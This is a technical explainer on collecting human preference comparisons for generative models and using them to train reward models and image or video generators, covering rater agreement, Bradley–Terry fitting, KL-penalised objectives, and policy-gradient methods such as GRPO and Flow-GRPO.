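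The method needs a separate estimate of μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 behaves exactly like a mostly careless one with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having staff label a few tens of samples. Thirty labels would leave a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a few hundred would be safer. The basic version also assumes that all users favor A equally, so someone who honestly prefers B's plainer style looks careless, and the filter would remove that person's preferences from the data. To address this, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) instead treats differences between users as something to learn, using the choices of the 631 most active people in Pick-a-Pic.

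*Crowd workers* are quick to recruit, and a team can pay for many opinions on each pair. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), comparing two sets of eight images took a rater 106 seconds on average and cost $0.50. Comparing two single images should cost much less. Crowd workers have no personal interest in the prompt, so the team has to add attention checks, such as a pair in which one answer is nonsense.

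*Paid annotators* can learn detailed rules, but someone has to recruit and supervise them. Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 61% of applicants after testing them on 300 groups of images. The final team of 57 had no special training in art. Annotators earned 20 yuan an hour (about $3), and checkers reviewed at least 10% of the work. A small team can bias the data, though. Most of these annotators were between 25 and 35, and they read the prompts in machine translation, which sometimes garbled names.

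*Experts* tend to agree with one another more than other annotators do. Xu and colleagues found that two researchers agreed on 71.2% of pairs and two annotators on 65.3%, although the figures varied widely from person to person. Experts are scarce, and their taste may differ from that of the people who will use the product. They are most useful for writing the rules and setting the entrance test for annotators. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs, then admitted only annotators who matched the artists on at least 16 of 20. Papers use the word "expert" loosely. The Pick-a-Pic paper, for example, uses it for the outsiders in its test, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers.

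### The main public image datasets

Four public datasets appear throughout research on image preferences.

| Dataset | Collected by | Size | Raters | Question | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Kirstain and colleagues | 583,747 training pairs in version 1 | 4,375 users of the app | Which of two images do you prefer, or is it a tie? | Outsiders match users 68.0% of the time (chance: 56.8%) |
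| ImageRewardDB | Xu and colleagues | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Trained annotators from a labelling company | Rate each image, then rank them all | 65.3% between two annotators |
| HPDv2 | Wu, Hao and colleagues | 798,090 choices among 433,760 images | 57 contractors | Rank the images by appeal and prompt match | 78.1% between two people |
| HPDv3 | Ma and colleagues | 1.17 million pairs from 1.08 million images | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | Which of two images is better in looks, prompt match and coherence? | 76.5% on average |

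The second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs, according to *FestDPO* (2026). HPDv3 builds on HPDv2 and also includes choices that users of the image generator Midjourney made for themselves.

The agreement figures for HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB are not comparable. HPDv2 contains many pairs in which one generator is far better than the other, and these raise its average. ImageRewardDB draws all its images from Stable Diffusion, so its pairs are closer in quality. The papers also measure agreement differently. For HPDv2, Ma and colleagues report 59.9% agreement, while its creators report 78.1%.

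Apart from the Midjourney choices, HPDv3's training set includes only pairs for which the "confidence level" among annotators exceeded 95%. If that means the share of annotators who agreed, only unanimous pairs qualify, since even 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Such a training set gives a reward model few examples of pairs that are hard to choose between.

### What more raters add

A label is correct, for present purposes, if it matches what most of the intended audience would choose. Suppose each rater is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The majority of three is then correct with probability

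3p² − 2p³

and the majority of five with probability

10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

| One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

We can estimate a rater's accuracy, p, from how often raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 65.3% agreement between ImageReward's annotators corresponds to an accuracy of about 78% each. A majority vote of three such raters would be right 87% of the time, and a vote of five would be right 92% of the time.

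Majority voting helps less in practice because errors concentrate on the hard pairs. If raters are 95% accurate on half the pairs and 60% accurate on the rest, their average accuracy is 77.5%. Three votes raise it only to 82%, and five to 84%. The extra votes correct few labels on the easy half and still leave many errors on the hard half. Asking two people first and adding a third only when they disagree costs less than always asking three and gives the same result.

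One label on each of three pairs is often better training data than three raters' labels on one pair, because a reward model can average out random errors across many examples. A test set needs cleaner labels. HPDv2 uses one annotator for each group of images in its training set and ten for each group in its test set.

### The same answers in text and in speech

Raters may judge the same content differently when they hear it than when they read it. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 prompts with two chatbot responses each and used a speech program to read the responses aloud. They recruited 106 crowd workers in the United States at $12 an hour and assigned each to read or listen. After excluding those who failed an attention check, they had 94 participants and about nine ratings per response. Participants read or heard the two responses one after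 the other, rated each on a slider from 1 to 100 that hid the number, and then chose a winner or declared a tie.

Readers and listeners favored the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement is noise, since many pairs were close and agreement rose when the researchers counted only the clearer ones. But a statistical test also showed that switching to speech changed preferences by different amounts on different prompts, with no overall direction. The winner changed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others.

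The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses and not from the raters. For one rater it was 0.31 in speech and 0.24 in text, which is poor. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability is about 0.58 for speech and 0.49 for text with three raters, and rises to 0.81 and 0.74 with nine. The difference between speech and text was not statistically significant. These figures come from ratings of single responses across all the prompts, so they overstate how reliably a panel can tell apart two similar responses to the same prompt.

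Whether they read or listened, participants rated the second response about 2.6 points higher. Longer responses also scored higher, but the effect was weaker in speech, where listeners can't see the length at a glance. When participants named a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 28 points in speech and 42 in text. A team that turns ratings into pairs therefore shouldn't reuse a cut-off chosen for text when the responses are spoken.

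A listening trial took 136 seconds on average, and a reading trial took 79. At $12 an hour, nine opinions per pair cost about $4.10 in speech and $2.40 in text. The study used synthetic speech and responses written to be read, so natural conversation might give different results. Its results are still a good reason to collect comparisons in the form users will encounter and to randomize the order.

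### A human crowd against simulated labels

Researchers often test new training methods with simulated raters that apply a known scoring formula, as Christiano and colleagues did. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared such labels with those of a real crowd. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips by choosing one of the clips, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label.

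In the first round, the crowd's label matched the simulated one on 75% of pairs for walking, 71% for standing and 58% for running. Yet agents trained on the crowd's labels from that round did better on all three tasks than agents trained on the simulated labels. The researchers attribute this to how the two handled clips of aimless flailing, which the crowd often called ties while the simulated rater always picked a winner, and this is another argument for allowing ties.

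The advantage later reversed. After the tenth and last round of feedback, the walkers trained on human labels earned 61% of the reference score for standing, 80% for walking and 53% for running, compared with 96%, 91% and 60% for those trained on simulated labels. The comparison favors the simulated rater, because the same formula produced its labels and the final scores, but the crowd evidently struggled to guide the walker once the clips showed behavior close to the goal. The walker they trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at times.

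Agreement within the crowd rose over the same period, with Fleiss' kappa going from about 0.1 to 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). People can therefore agree more while their comparisons become less useful for training, for example when they all overlook the same fault.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether keeping only the pairs with the most crowd agreement helps. After one round of feedback, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave 56% of the reference score for walking, compared with 87% for 100 random pairs. Random pairs were also better for standing, and for running the difference was within the noise. The 100 pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three tasks. A likely reason for the weak results with high-agreement pairs is that most of them are obvious and teach the reward model little about closer cases.

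## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

Most developers fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores of two outputs into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other.

### From scores to probabilities

Suppose each output has a positive strength w and wins in proportion to its share of the pair's combined strength:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

An output with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. A neural network can produce negative numbers as well as positive ones, so the model sets w = e^r, where r is the network's score and e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) gives

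P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If picture A scores 1.2 and picture B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 69%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' points; a gap of 0.8 corresponds to about 139 points. They scored clips of robots and games by adding up the predicted rewards of all the steps in each clip.

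Training needs a measure of how wrong a prediction was. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −[μ ln P + (1 − μ) ln(1 − P)]

where P is the predicted chance that A wins, ln is the natural logarithm, and μ is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the rater chose A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if the rater chose B. Always predicting 50% would cost 0.69 per comparison.

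Training changes the network in small steps that reduce the average loss over all comparisons. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart or together, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the choice the rater did not make. If the model gave A a probability of 0.69, the strength is 0.31 when the rater chooses A and 0.69 in the other direction when the rater chooses B, so surprising choices change the model more.

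### Random answers and ties

Raters sometimes click the wrong picture, even when one is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. The prediction in the example then falls slightly, to

0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.67

Assuming that 10% of answers are random matters more when the two scores are far apart. With a score difference of 8, the plain formula gives the worse output a 0.03% chance of being chosen, and one careless click on it produces a loss of 8. Under the assumption, that chance never falls below 5% and the loss never exceeds 3, so one mistake can't distort the scores nearly as much.

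For a tie, developers commonly set μ to 0.5. The loss is then smallest when the two scores are equal, so training on a tie moves them closer together. This is convenient but crude, because the formula gives no probability to a tie and so treats a judgment that A and B are equally good exactly like a pair on which half the raters chose A and half chose B.

A model trained this way needs a separate rule for predicting ties. Kirstain and colleagues predict a tie when the two outputs' chances of winning differ by less than a threshold, which they choose on a separate set of comparisons. In the example, the chances are 69% and 31%, so the model would predict a tie only if the threshold were above 38 percentage points.

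### Only differences between scores matter

Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the difference at 0.8 and the prediction at 69%, so comparisons can't determine where zero is. If raters only compare pictures made for the same prompt, each prompt can have its own zero point, and a lighthouse picture that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a cat picture that scores 1.

Developers have to fix the zero point themselves. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled the rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training on them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the reward model's parameters to add up to zero in its theoretical analysis.

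The predicted chance depends on the size of the difference between the scores, so doubling both scores would raise it from 69% to 83%. If the training data has one judgment per pair and the network memorizes them all, it can keep reducing the loss by pushing the scores further apart, which makes it overconfident about new pairs. Developers check for this by measuring the loss on comparisons they kept out of training.

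### What several reward models add

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Christiano and colleagues trained each model on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. Each model's scores have their own zero point and scale, so they normalized each model's scores separately before averaging them.

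Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces errors peculiar to one member. Disagreement between members is also a rough sign that a score is unreliable. For the difference in score between A and B, estimates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 suggest a more reliable prediction than estimates of −1.2, 0.8 and 2.8, although both sets average 0.8. An ensemble does not protect against errors that all its members share. If every rater overlooked extra fingers, all the members will probably fail to penalize them, and their scores will show no disagreement to reveal the error.

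### How developers build reward models for images

Most teams have too few comparisons to teach a network what a dog or a sunset looks like, so they start from a network that already relates pictures to text and train it further on human choices.

PickScore, by Kirstain and colleagues, starts from CLIP, which researchers trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP has one network that turns a text into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a picture. The score is

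r = T × (text vector · image vector)

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and T is a learned scaling factor. Before preference training, the score mostly reflects whether the picture shows what the prompt mentions. Training on comparisons changes both networks so that better-liked pictures score higher. It took less than an hour on eight GPUs. PickScore often chose more attractive pictures than CLIP did, sometimes at the expense of following the prompt.

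HPSv2, by Wu, Hao and colleagues, uses the same kind of score but trains only the later layers of CLIP's two networks.

ImageReward, by Xu and colleagues, starts from BLIP, another image-text model. It combines the features of the prompt and the picture before a small final network produces the score, so it can relate particular words to particular parts of the picture. The researchers trained it on pairs taken from each annotator's ranking. The model overfitted quickly, and they got the best results by keeping 70% of its layers fixed. Increasing the training data from 1,000 prompts to about 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

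HPSv3, by Ma and colleagues, starts from Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. It produces an average score and a spread for each picture. To predict a comparison, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both pictures' score distributions. If the average scores are again 1.2 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 1, the predicted chance for A drops from 69% to about 64%. The model can therefore represent uncertainty about a pair without giving both pictures the same average score.

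The larger starting network accounts for most of HPSv3's improvement. On the HPDv3 test set, a version based on CLIP reached 63.5% accuracy, and the Qwen2-VL version with ordinary scores reached 76.3%. Adding the spread raised that to 76.9%. On Pick-a-Pic, it raised accuracy more, from 70.6% to 72.8%, perhaps because each comparison there has a single answer from an ordinary user, which makes the data noisier.

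### Accuracy and the limit set by disagreement

Accuracy here is the percentage of held-out comparisons in which the reward model ranks the human-preferred picture higher. Guessing scores 50%, except on Pick-a-Pic, where partial credit for ties raises it to 56.8%. The models' accuracy figures come from Ma and colleagues.

| | ImageReward test set | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
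| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| People | 65.3% (two annotators) | 68.0% (outsider predicting user) | 78.1% (two people) | 76.5% (average agreement) |

A reward model's accuracy depends heavily on whose comparisons it learned from. PickScore is almost seven points more accurate than HPSv2 on Pick-a-Pic but less accurate on HPDv2. HPSv2's 83.3% on HPDv2 is somewhat inflated, because Wu, Hao and colleagues chose its training settings to maximize accuracy on that test set.

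Several models score higher than the human agreement rate. A single rater sides with the majority more often than two raters agree with each other, so a model that always picks the majority's favorite can exceed that rate. By the earlier formula for estimating a rater's accuracy, the 78.1% agreement on HPDv2 implies a limit of about 87.5% on a model's score. Wu, Hao and colleagues found that one person matched the average ranking 85.0% of the time, so HPSv3 has nearly reached the limit on that dataset.

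For the ImageReward test set, the same formula gave 78%, well above any of these models. That estimate is shaky, though, because Xu and colleagues found in a separate check on 40 prompts that single annotators matched the majority only 53.9% of the time. That rate is hard to reconcile with 65.3% agreement between individuals.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicts users' choices better than other people do, but that is little evidence that it has better judgment than the users themselves.

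A reward model that misjudges many individual pairs can still be useful for comparing average scores, because its errors partly cancel. For example, HPSv3's ranking of 11 image generators had a correlation of 0.94 with the human ranking.

### Raters with different tastes

Using a single score for all raters means assuming that they broadly want the same thing and differ only by chance. Suppose 60% of them love minimalist posters and 40% love ornate ones. As a group, they choose the minimalist poster 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.4 higher. The model would give the same scores if every rater weakly preferred the minimalist poster. A generator trained on these scores will tend to make minimalist posters for everyone.

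Collecting more pairwise comparisons does not necessarily reveal that annotators fall into groups with different preferences. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three pictures A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pairwise comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations. Rankings of all three pictures would distinguish the populations, because B always comes second in the first one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, while rankings of three or more outputs can make this possible.

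Recording who made each choice also helps, because a developer can then fit a score to each person's choices. *Personalize at Test Time* did this for Pick-a-Pic's most active users, setting aside 50 comparisons from each to test the predictions. Such a method has much less data on someone who has made only five choices.

### Preferences that go in circles

People may also prefer picture A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen when a different quality decides each comparison, for example prompt match in one, color in another and a distorted hand in the third. No set of scores can reproduce such a cycle, since A would have to score higher than itself. If each of these three preferences holds 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model fits best by giving all three pictures the same score, which predicts 50% for every comparison.

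Even without a cycle, scores can fail to fit the preference probabilities because there are so few scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model has only n − 1 free parameters to fit the probabilities of all the pairs among n outputs. For ten pictures, that is 9 parameters for 45 probabilities.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) divides preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. Suppose people choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C 69%, and A over C only 70%. The first two results imply score differences of 0.8 each, so A should lead C by 1.6 and win 83% of the time. The observed 70% implies a lead of only 0.85. The closest scores, by least squares, put A ahead of B and B ahead of C by 0.55 each, which leaves a cyclic part of 0.25 on each pair. Most people still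 choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. Actual cycles appear only when the cyclic part outweighs the rest, so a poor fit doesn't prove that preferences form a cycle.

### Judging actions by regret

The usual method for comparing clips of behavior assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a counterexample from a task that deducts one point per step. Two clips both total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each clip equally often, although most people would probably prefer one of them.

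The alternative is that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which the actions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. When every action has a certain result,

regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a position. Suppose a robot is five steps from a door and loses a point for every step until it gets there, so V(start) is −5. Two steps towards the door cost 2 points and leave 3 to lose, for a regret of 0. Two steps away also cost 2 points but leave 7 to lose, for a regret of 4. Using regret with a minus sign as the score, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% of raters will choose the clip in which the robot approaches the door.

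*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested both assumptions on human choices in a simple grid world. Regret described the choices better and led to reward functions that performed better. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) extended the use of regret to simulated robot arms, training the control program directly, without a reward model. Their comparisons were generated with the regret formula rather than by people, so the experiment shows that the method can use such comparisons, but not that people choose this way.

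Judging regret also requires the rater to know what the best behavior would have been, which is hard for a non-expert. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which raters only need to understand how the current program is likely to continue after the clip. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) examines how developers can try to change the way raters answer.

The choice between regret and summed reward matters little for finished pictures. The same paper notes that the two give identical predictions when each action has only one possible result and both sequences start from the same place and run to the end. Two complete pictures for one prompt nearly meet these conditions. Excerpts from a song or film don't, because they stop before the end, and a person may prefer the one that seems to be building toward something better.

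### Using several scores

Developers can train a separate reward model for each quality and combine the scores with weights. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2026) use four reward models for video in *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation*: the look of the whole video, the look of single frames, the quality of motion, and the match with the prompt. They found the weights hard to set because overemphasizing the prompt could make videos look less natural, and overemphasizing motion or beauty could weaken the match with the prompt.

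Suppose a plain picture with a red cube correctly placed beside a blue sphere scores 2 for prompt match and 0.5 for beauty, while a prettier picture with the cube on the wrong side scores 0 and 1.5. If both weights are 1, the correct picture wins, 2.5 to 1.5. If the weight on prompt match drops to 0.3, the prettier one wins, 1.5 to 1.1. A weighted sum is still a single score, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences, but it lets developers choose the trade-off openly and change it without collecting new comparisons.

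### Learning from whole lists

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best output, then the best of those left, and so on. With scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 for A, B and C, the chance of choosing A first is

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4 + e^0) = 0.57

The chance of then choosing B over C is 0.60, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.34. With two outputs, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

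InstructGPT's developers split their rankings into pairs instead. Zhu and colleagues proved that both approaches find the right scores given enough data, but that fitting whole rankings makes better use of each ranking, because splitting treats overlapping pairs as independent evidence. The proof assumes that the score is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula.

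They also found that, in both approaches, always choosing the highest-scoring output can fail even when the estimated scores are accurate on the whole. An output that rarely appeared in the comparisons may score highly by accident. To address this, they lower the scores of such outputs before choosing.

Rankings still leave out how much better one output is than the next. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) uses the size of these gaps to train an image generator. Its method, Diffusion LAIR, scores all the pictures for a prompt with an existing reward model, converts the scores to shares that add up to 1, and subtracts the average share from each to get the picture's weight. Scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0 become weights of +0.24, −0.08 and −0.16. Training makes the generator better than its reference model at removing noise from pictures with positive weights, and worse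 for those with negative weights, by amounts proportional to the weights. Diffusion LAIR beat pairwise methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. But the gaps come from a reward model, not from people, so any errors in their size pass into the generator.

### A Nash equilibrium of preferences

A more radical answer to cycles is to give up scores and work with the probability that one output beats another. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, treat training as a game between two generators, p₁ and p₂. The first tries to raise this quantity and the second to lower it:

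P(p₁ beats p₂) − τ KL(p₁, reference) + τ KL(p₂, reference)

P is the chance that a rater prefers the first generator's picture, and τ sets the strength of the KL penalties. A pair of generators is a Nash equilibrium if neither can do better by changing alone.

In the 70% cycle described earlier, a generator that always makes picture A loses to one that always makes C. If the penalties are negligible, the equilibrium is to make A, B and C equally often, because no other generator can then win more than half the comparisons.

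Diff.-NPO approximates this game by having the generator compete with its previous version. For each prompt, the generator makes eight pictures, and five automatic scorers rank them. The pictures with the best and worst average ranks become the preferred and rejected outputs. Training then raises the probability of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one while keeping the generator close to both its previous version and the reference model. Weighting the previous version and the reference model equally worked best overall.

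On Pick-a-Pic prompts, the trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat the original in 78.5% of comparisons, averaged over the five scorers. A version trained with DPO on newly generated pictures won 74.8%. The training preferences came from the same five scorers, so these results don't show that people would like the pictures more.

The results also do not show that the method handles cycles. The average ranks put the eight pictures in each group in a single order, so the training preferences could not contain a cycle. The improvement probably came from another part of the method, such as staying close to the previous version.

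## Training the generator against the reward model

Developers train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far the generator drifts from the reference model. They limit this drift because the scores become less reliable for outputs unlike those that people compared.

### The objective

For a prompt c, most methods try to maximize

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(generator, reference)

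Here E[r(x, c)] is the average score of the pictures x that the generator makes for the prompt. KL, the drift from the reference model, is the average over the same pictures of

ln [p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)]

where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the generator and the reference model give to x. A picture that the generator makes twice as often as the reference model does has a value of ln 2, or 0.69. The weight β sets how many points of reward each unit of drift costs.

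Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, give the formula for the ideal generator under this objective:

p(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · e^(r(x, c)/β) / Z

Each picture's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, then normalized by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores doesn't matter here. A picture that the reference model never makes still has zero probability, however high its score.

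Suppose the reference model puts the red cube on the correct side of the blue sphere in 20% of its pictures and on the wrong side in 79.9%. The remaining 0.1% have a garish plastic look that the reward model overrates. The reward model gives these three groups scores of 1, 0 and 2, respectively.

| Penalty weight β | Correct | Wrong side | Garish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 79.9% | 0.1% |
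| 10 | 21.6% | 78.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40.3% | 59.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | almost 0% | 99.1% |

With β at 10, training achieves almost nothing. With β at 1, the share of correct pictures doubles. With β at 0.1, nearly every picture has the garish look, which almost never appeared before training. Developers have to find a suitable β by trial and error, because it depends on the scale of the scores and on how inaccurate the reward model is.

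Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the penalty on the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in *Flow-GRPO*. They used GenEval as the reward, which automatically checks whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With β at 0.04, accuracy reached the same 95% and quality stayed at 4.01, although training took longer. When they used PickScore as the reward, leaving out the penalty did not reduce measured quality, but it made pictures generated from the same prompt nearly identical.

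### Policy gradients for an autoregressive model

To raise the average score, developers need its gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Nobody can add up the scores of all possible outputs. But because the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of ln p, the sum becomes an average that a computer can estimate from a few samples:

∇E[r(x)] = E[r(x) · ∇ln p(x)]

The formula uses only the value of the score, so the reward can come from a neural network, a program that counts objects or a person. For an autoregressive model, ln p(x) is the sum of the token log probabilities, which the model already computes.

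One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator produces several outputs for a prompt, and the computer records the probability of each chosen token.
2. The reward model scores each complete output. Developers subtract the KL penalty from the score or add it to the training loss.
3. They subtract a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt. The remainder is the output's *advantage*.
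4. Training makes every token in an output with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in an output with a negative one less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Without the baseline, if all the scores were positive, training would push the generator towards every output it made, including the bad ones. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, but it makes the estimate much less noisy. All the tokens in an output still share one advantage, so if a picture scores well because the cube is in the right place, training also reinforces the patches of grey background. These accidental effects cancel out only over many samples.

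This basic form, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and MusicRL's developers used it for music. It allows only one adjustment per batch of outputs, because the outputs have to come from the current generator. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, gets several adjustments from each batch. It weights each decision by the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

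where A is the advantage and "clip" keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, training gains nothing from making a good decision more than 20% more probable than it was when the generator made it, or a bad one more than 20% less probable.

PPO usually needs another large network to predict the baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) instead takes the baseline from a group of outputs for the same prompt:

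A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.212. The advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so training moves the generator away from the worst picture and towards the best, while the middle two have no effect. (Dividing by three in the standard deviation, as some software does, would give ±1.22.)

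The division can magnify tiny differences between scores. Scores of 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51 produce exactly the same advantages as scores ten times as far apart, although the reward model rates those pictures almost equally and the differences may be noise. If all four scores are equal, the generator learns nothing from the prompt.

Developers have applied GRPO to image generators that work token by token. According to *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), one such model, SimpleAR, followed prompts better and made better-looking images after supervised fine-tuning and GRPO. Image tokens cause problems of their own, and *Learning What to Trust* (2025) describes a method, STAGE, for dealing with two of them, contradictory gradients and unstable randomness in the choice of tokens. One likely cause of the contradictory gradients is that two nearly identical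 patches can have different tokens, so training may reward one and penalize the other.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Calculating the exact probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, so the policy gradient formula does not apply directly. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the step number and a noisy picture, and produces a slightly cleaner picture. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the result.

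The probability of a single step is easy to compute. A standard diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise each time, so the next picture follows a normal distribution around a mean μ that the network predicts:

ln p(x_next) = −‖x_next − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where σ is the size of the fresh noise. The sum of these terms over all steps takes the place of the sum over tokens. If the network predicts 0.40 for a pixel and the random noise moves it to 0.45, a good final score shifts the prediction for that situation towards 0.45, and a bad one shifts it away. The model learns from which of its random detours turned out well.

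The researchers called the method DDPO and tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In separate runs, they rewarded small file size, large file size and predicted beauty, using up to 398 animal names as prompts. DDPO beat reward-weighted regression on all three rewards. Reward-weighted regression trains the model to imitate its own outputs, giving more weight to those with high scores. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each picture, and the reward was the description's similarity to the prompt. The original model never succeeded with "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have produced no useful signal. Pictures for that prompt still improved because the model was also learning from easier animals and activities. Most pictures also became more cartoon-like, although nobody had requested that style.

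DPOK appeared the same year and also used policy gradients on the denoising steps. It added a KL penalty and took its reward from ImageReward. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Neither method was ready for large-scale use. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *DanceGRPO* that such methods became unstable with more than about 100 prompts. That limit seems too low for the simple animal prompts, but when Xue, Wu and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to flow models, training always diverged.

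### Adding randomness to flow models

A flow model normally makes no random choices after the initial noise, so each noisy picture leads to exactly one next picture. This means there are no alternative steps to learn from, and the probability ratio in PPO and GRPO takes a lot of computation. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solve both problems by adding fresh noise at every step during training and adjusting the direction of each step to compensate.

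With t running from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished picture, as before, and v the predicted direction, an ordinary step of length Δ moves the picture from x to x + vΔ. Flow-GRPO's step, rewritten with time running in this direction, is

x_next = x + [v − σ²(x − tv) / (2(1 − t))]Δ + σ√Δ · ε

where ε is now fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The quantity x − tv is the network's estimate of the noise the picture started from. The formula removes a little extra of that old noise to make room for the new. As a result, the noisy pictures at each stage have the same overall distribution as before, apart from small errors that come from taking steps of finite length.

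In the earlier example, a pixel was at 0.3 a quarter of the way along, with a predicted direction of 0.8. An ordinary step of 0.1 moves it to 0.38. Liu and colleagues add fresh noise to each step and set σ to a√((1 − t)/t), with a at 0.7, which gives 1.21 at this point. The pixel's new value then has a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Two copies of the same noisy picture can therefore develop quite differently, and the reward model can compare the results. Because each step still follows a normal distribution, the KL penalty is the squared distance between the directions that the trained and reference models predict, times a known factor.

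Learning was slow when the noise level *a* was 0.1 and fastest when it was 0.7. Raising it further, up to 1.0, gave no added benefit. Much larger values ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Liu and colleagues also cut the number of generation steps during training from 40 to 10, which made training more than four times faster. The 10-step pictures have blurred details and shifted colours, but GRPO depends only on how the pictures in a group compare with each other. The finished model still generates with 40 steps and no added noise.

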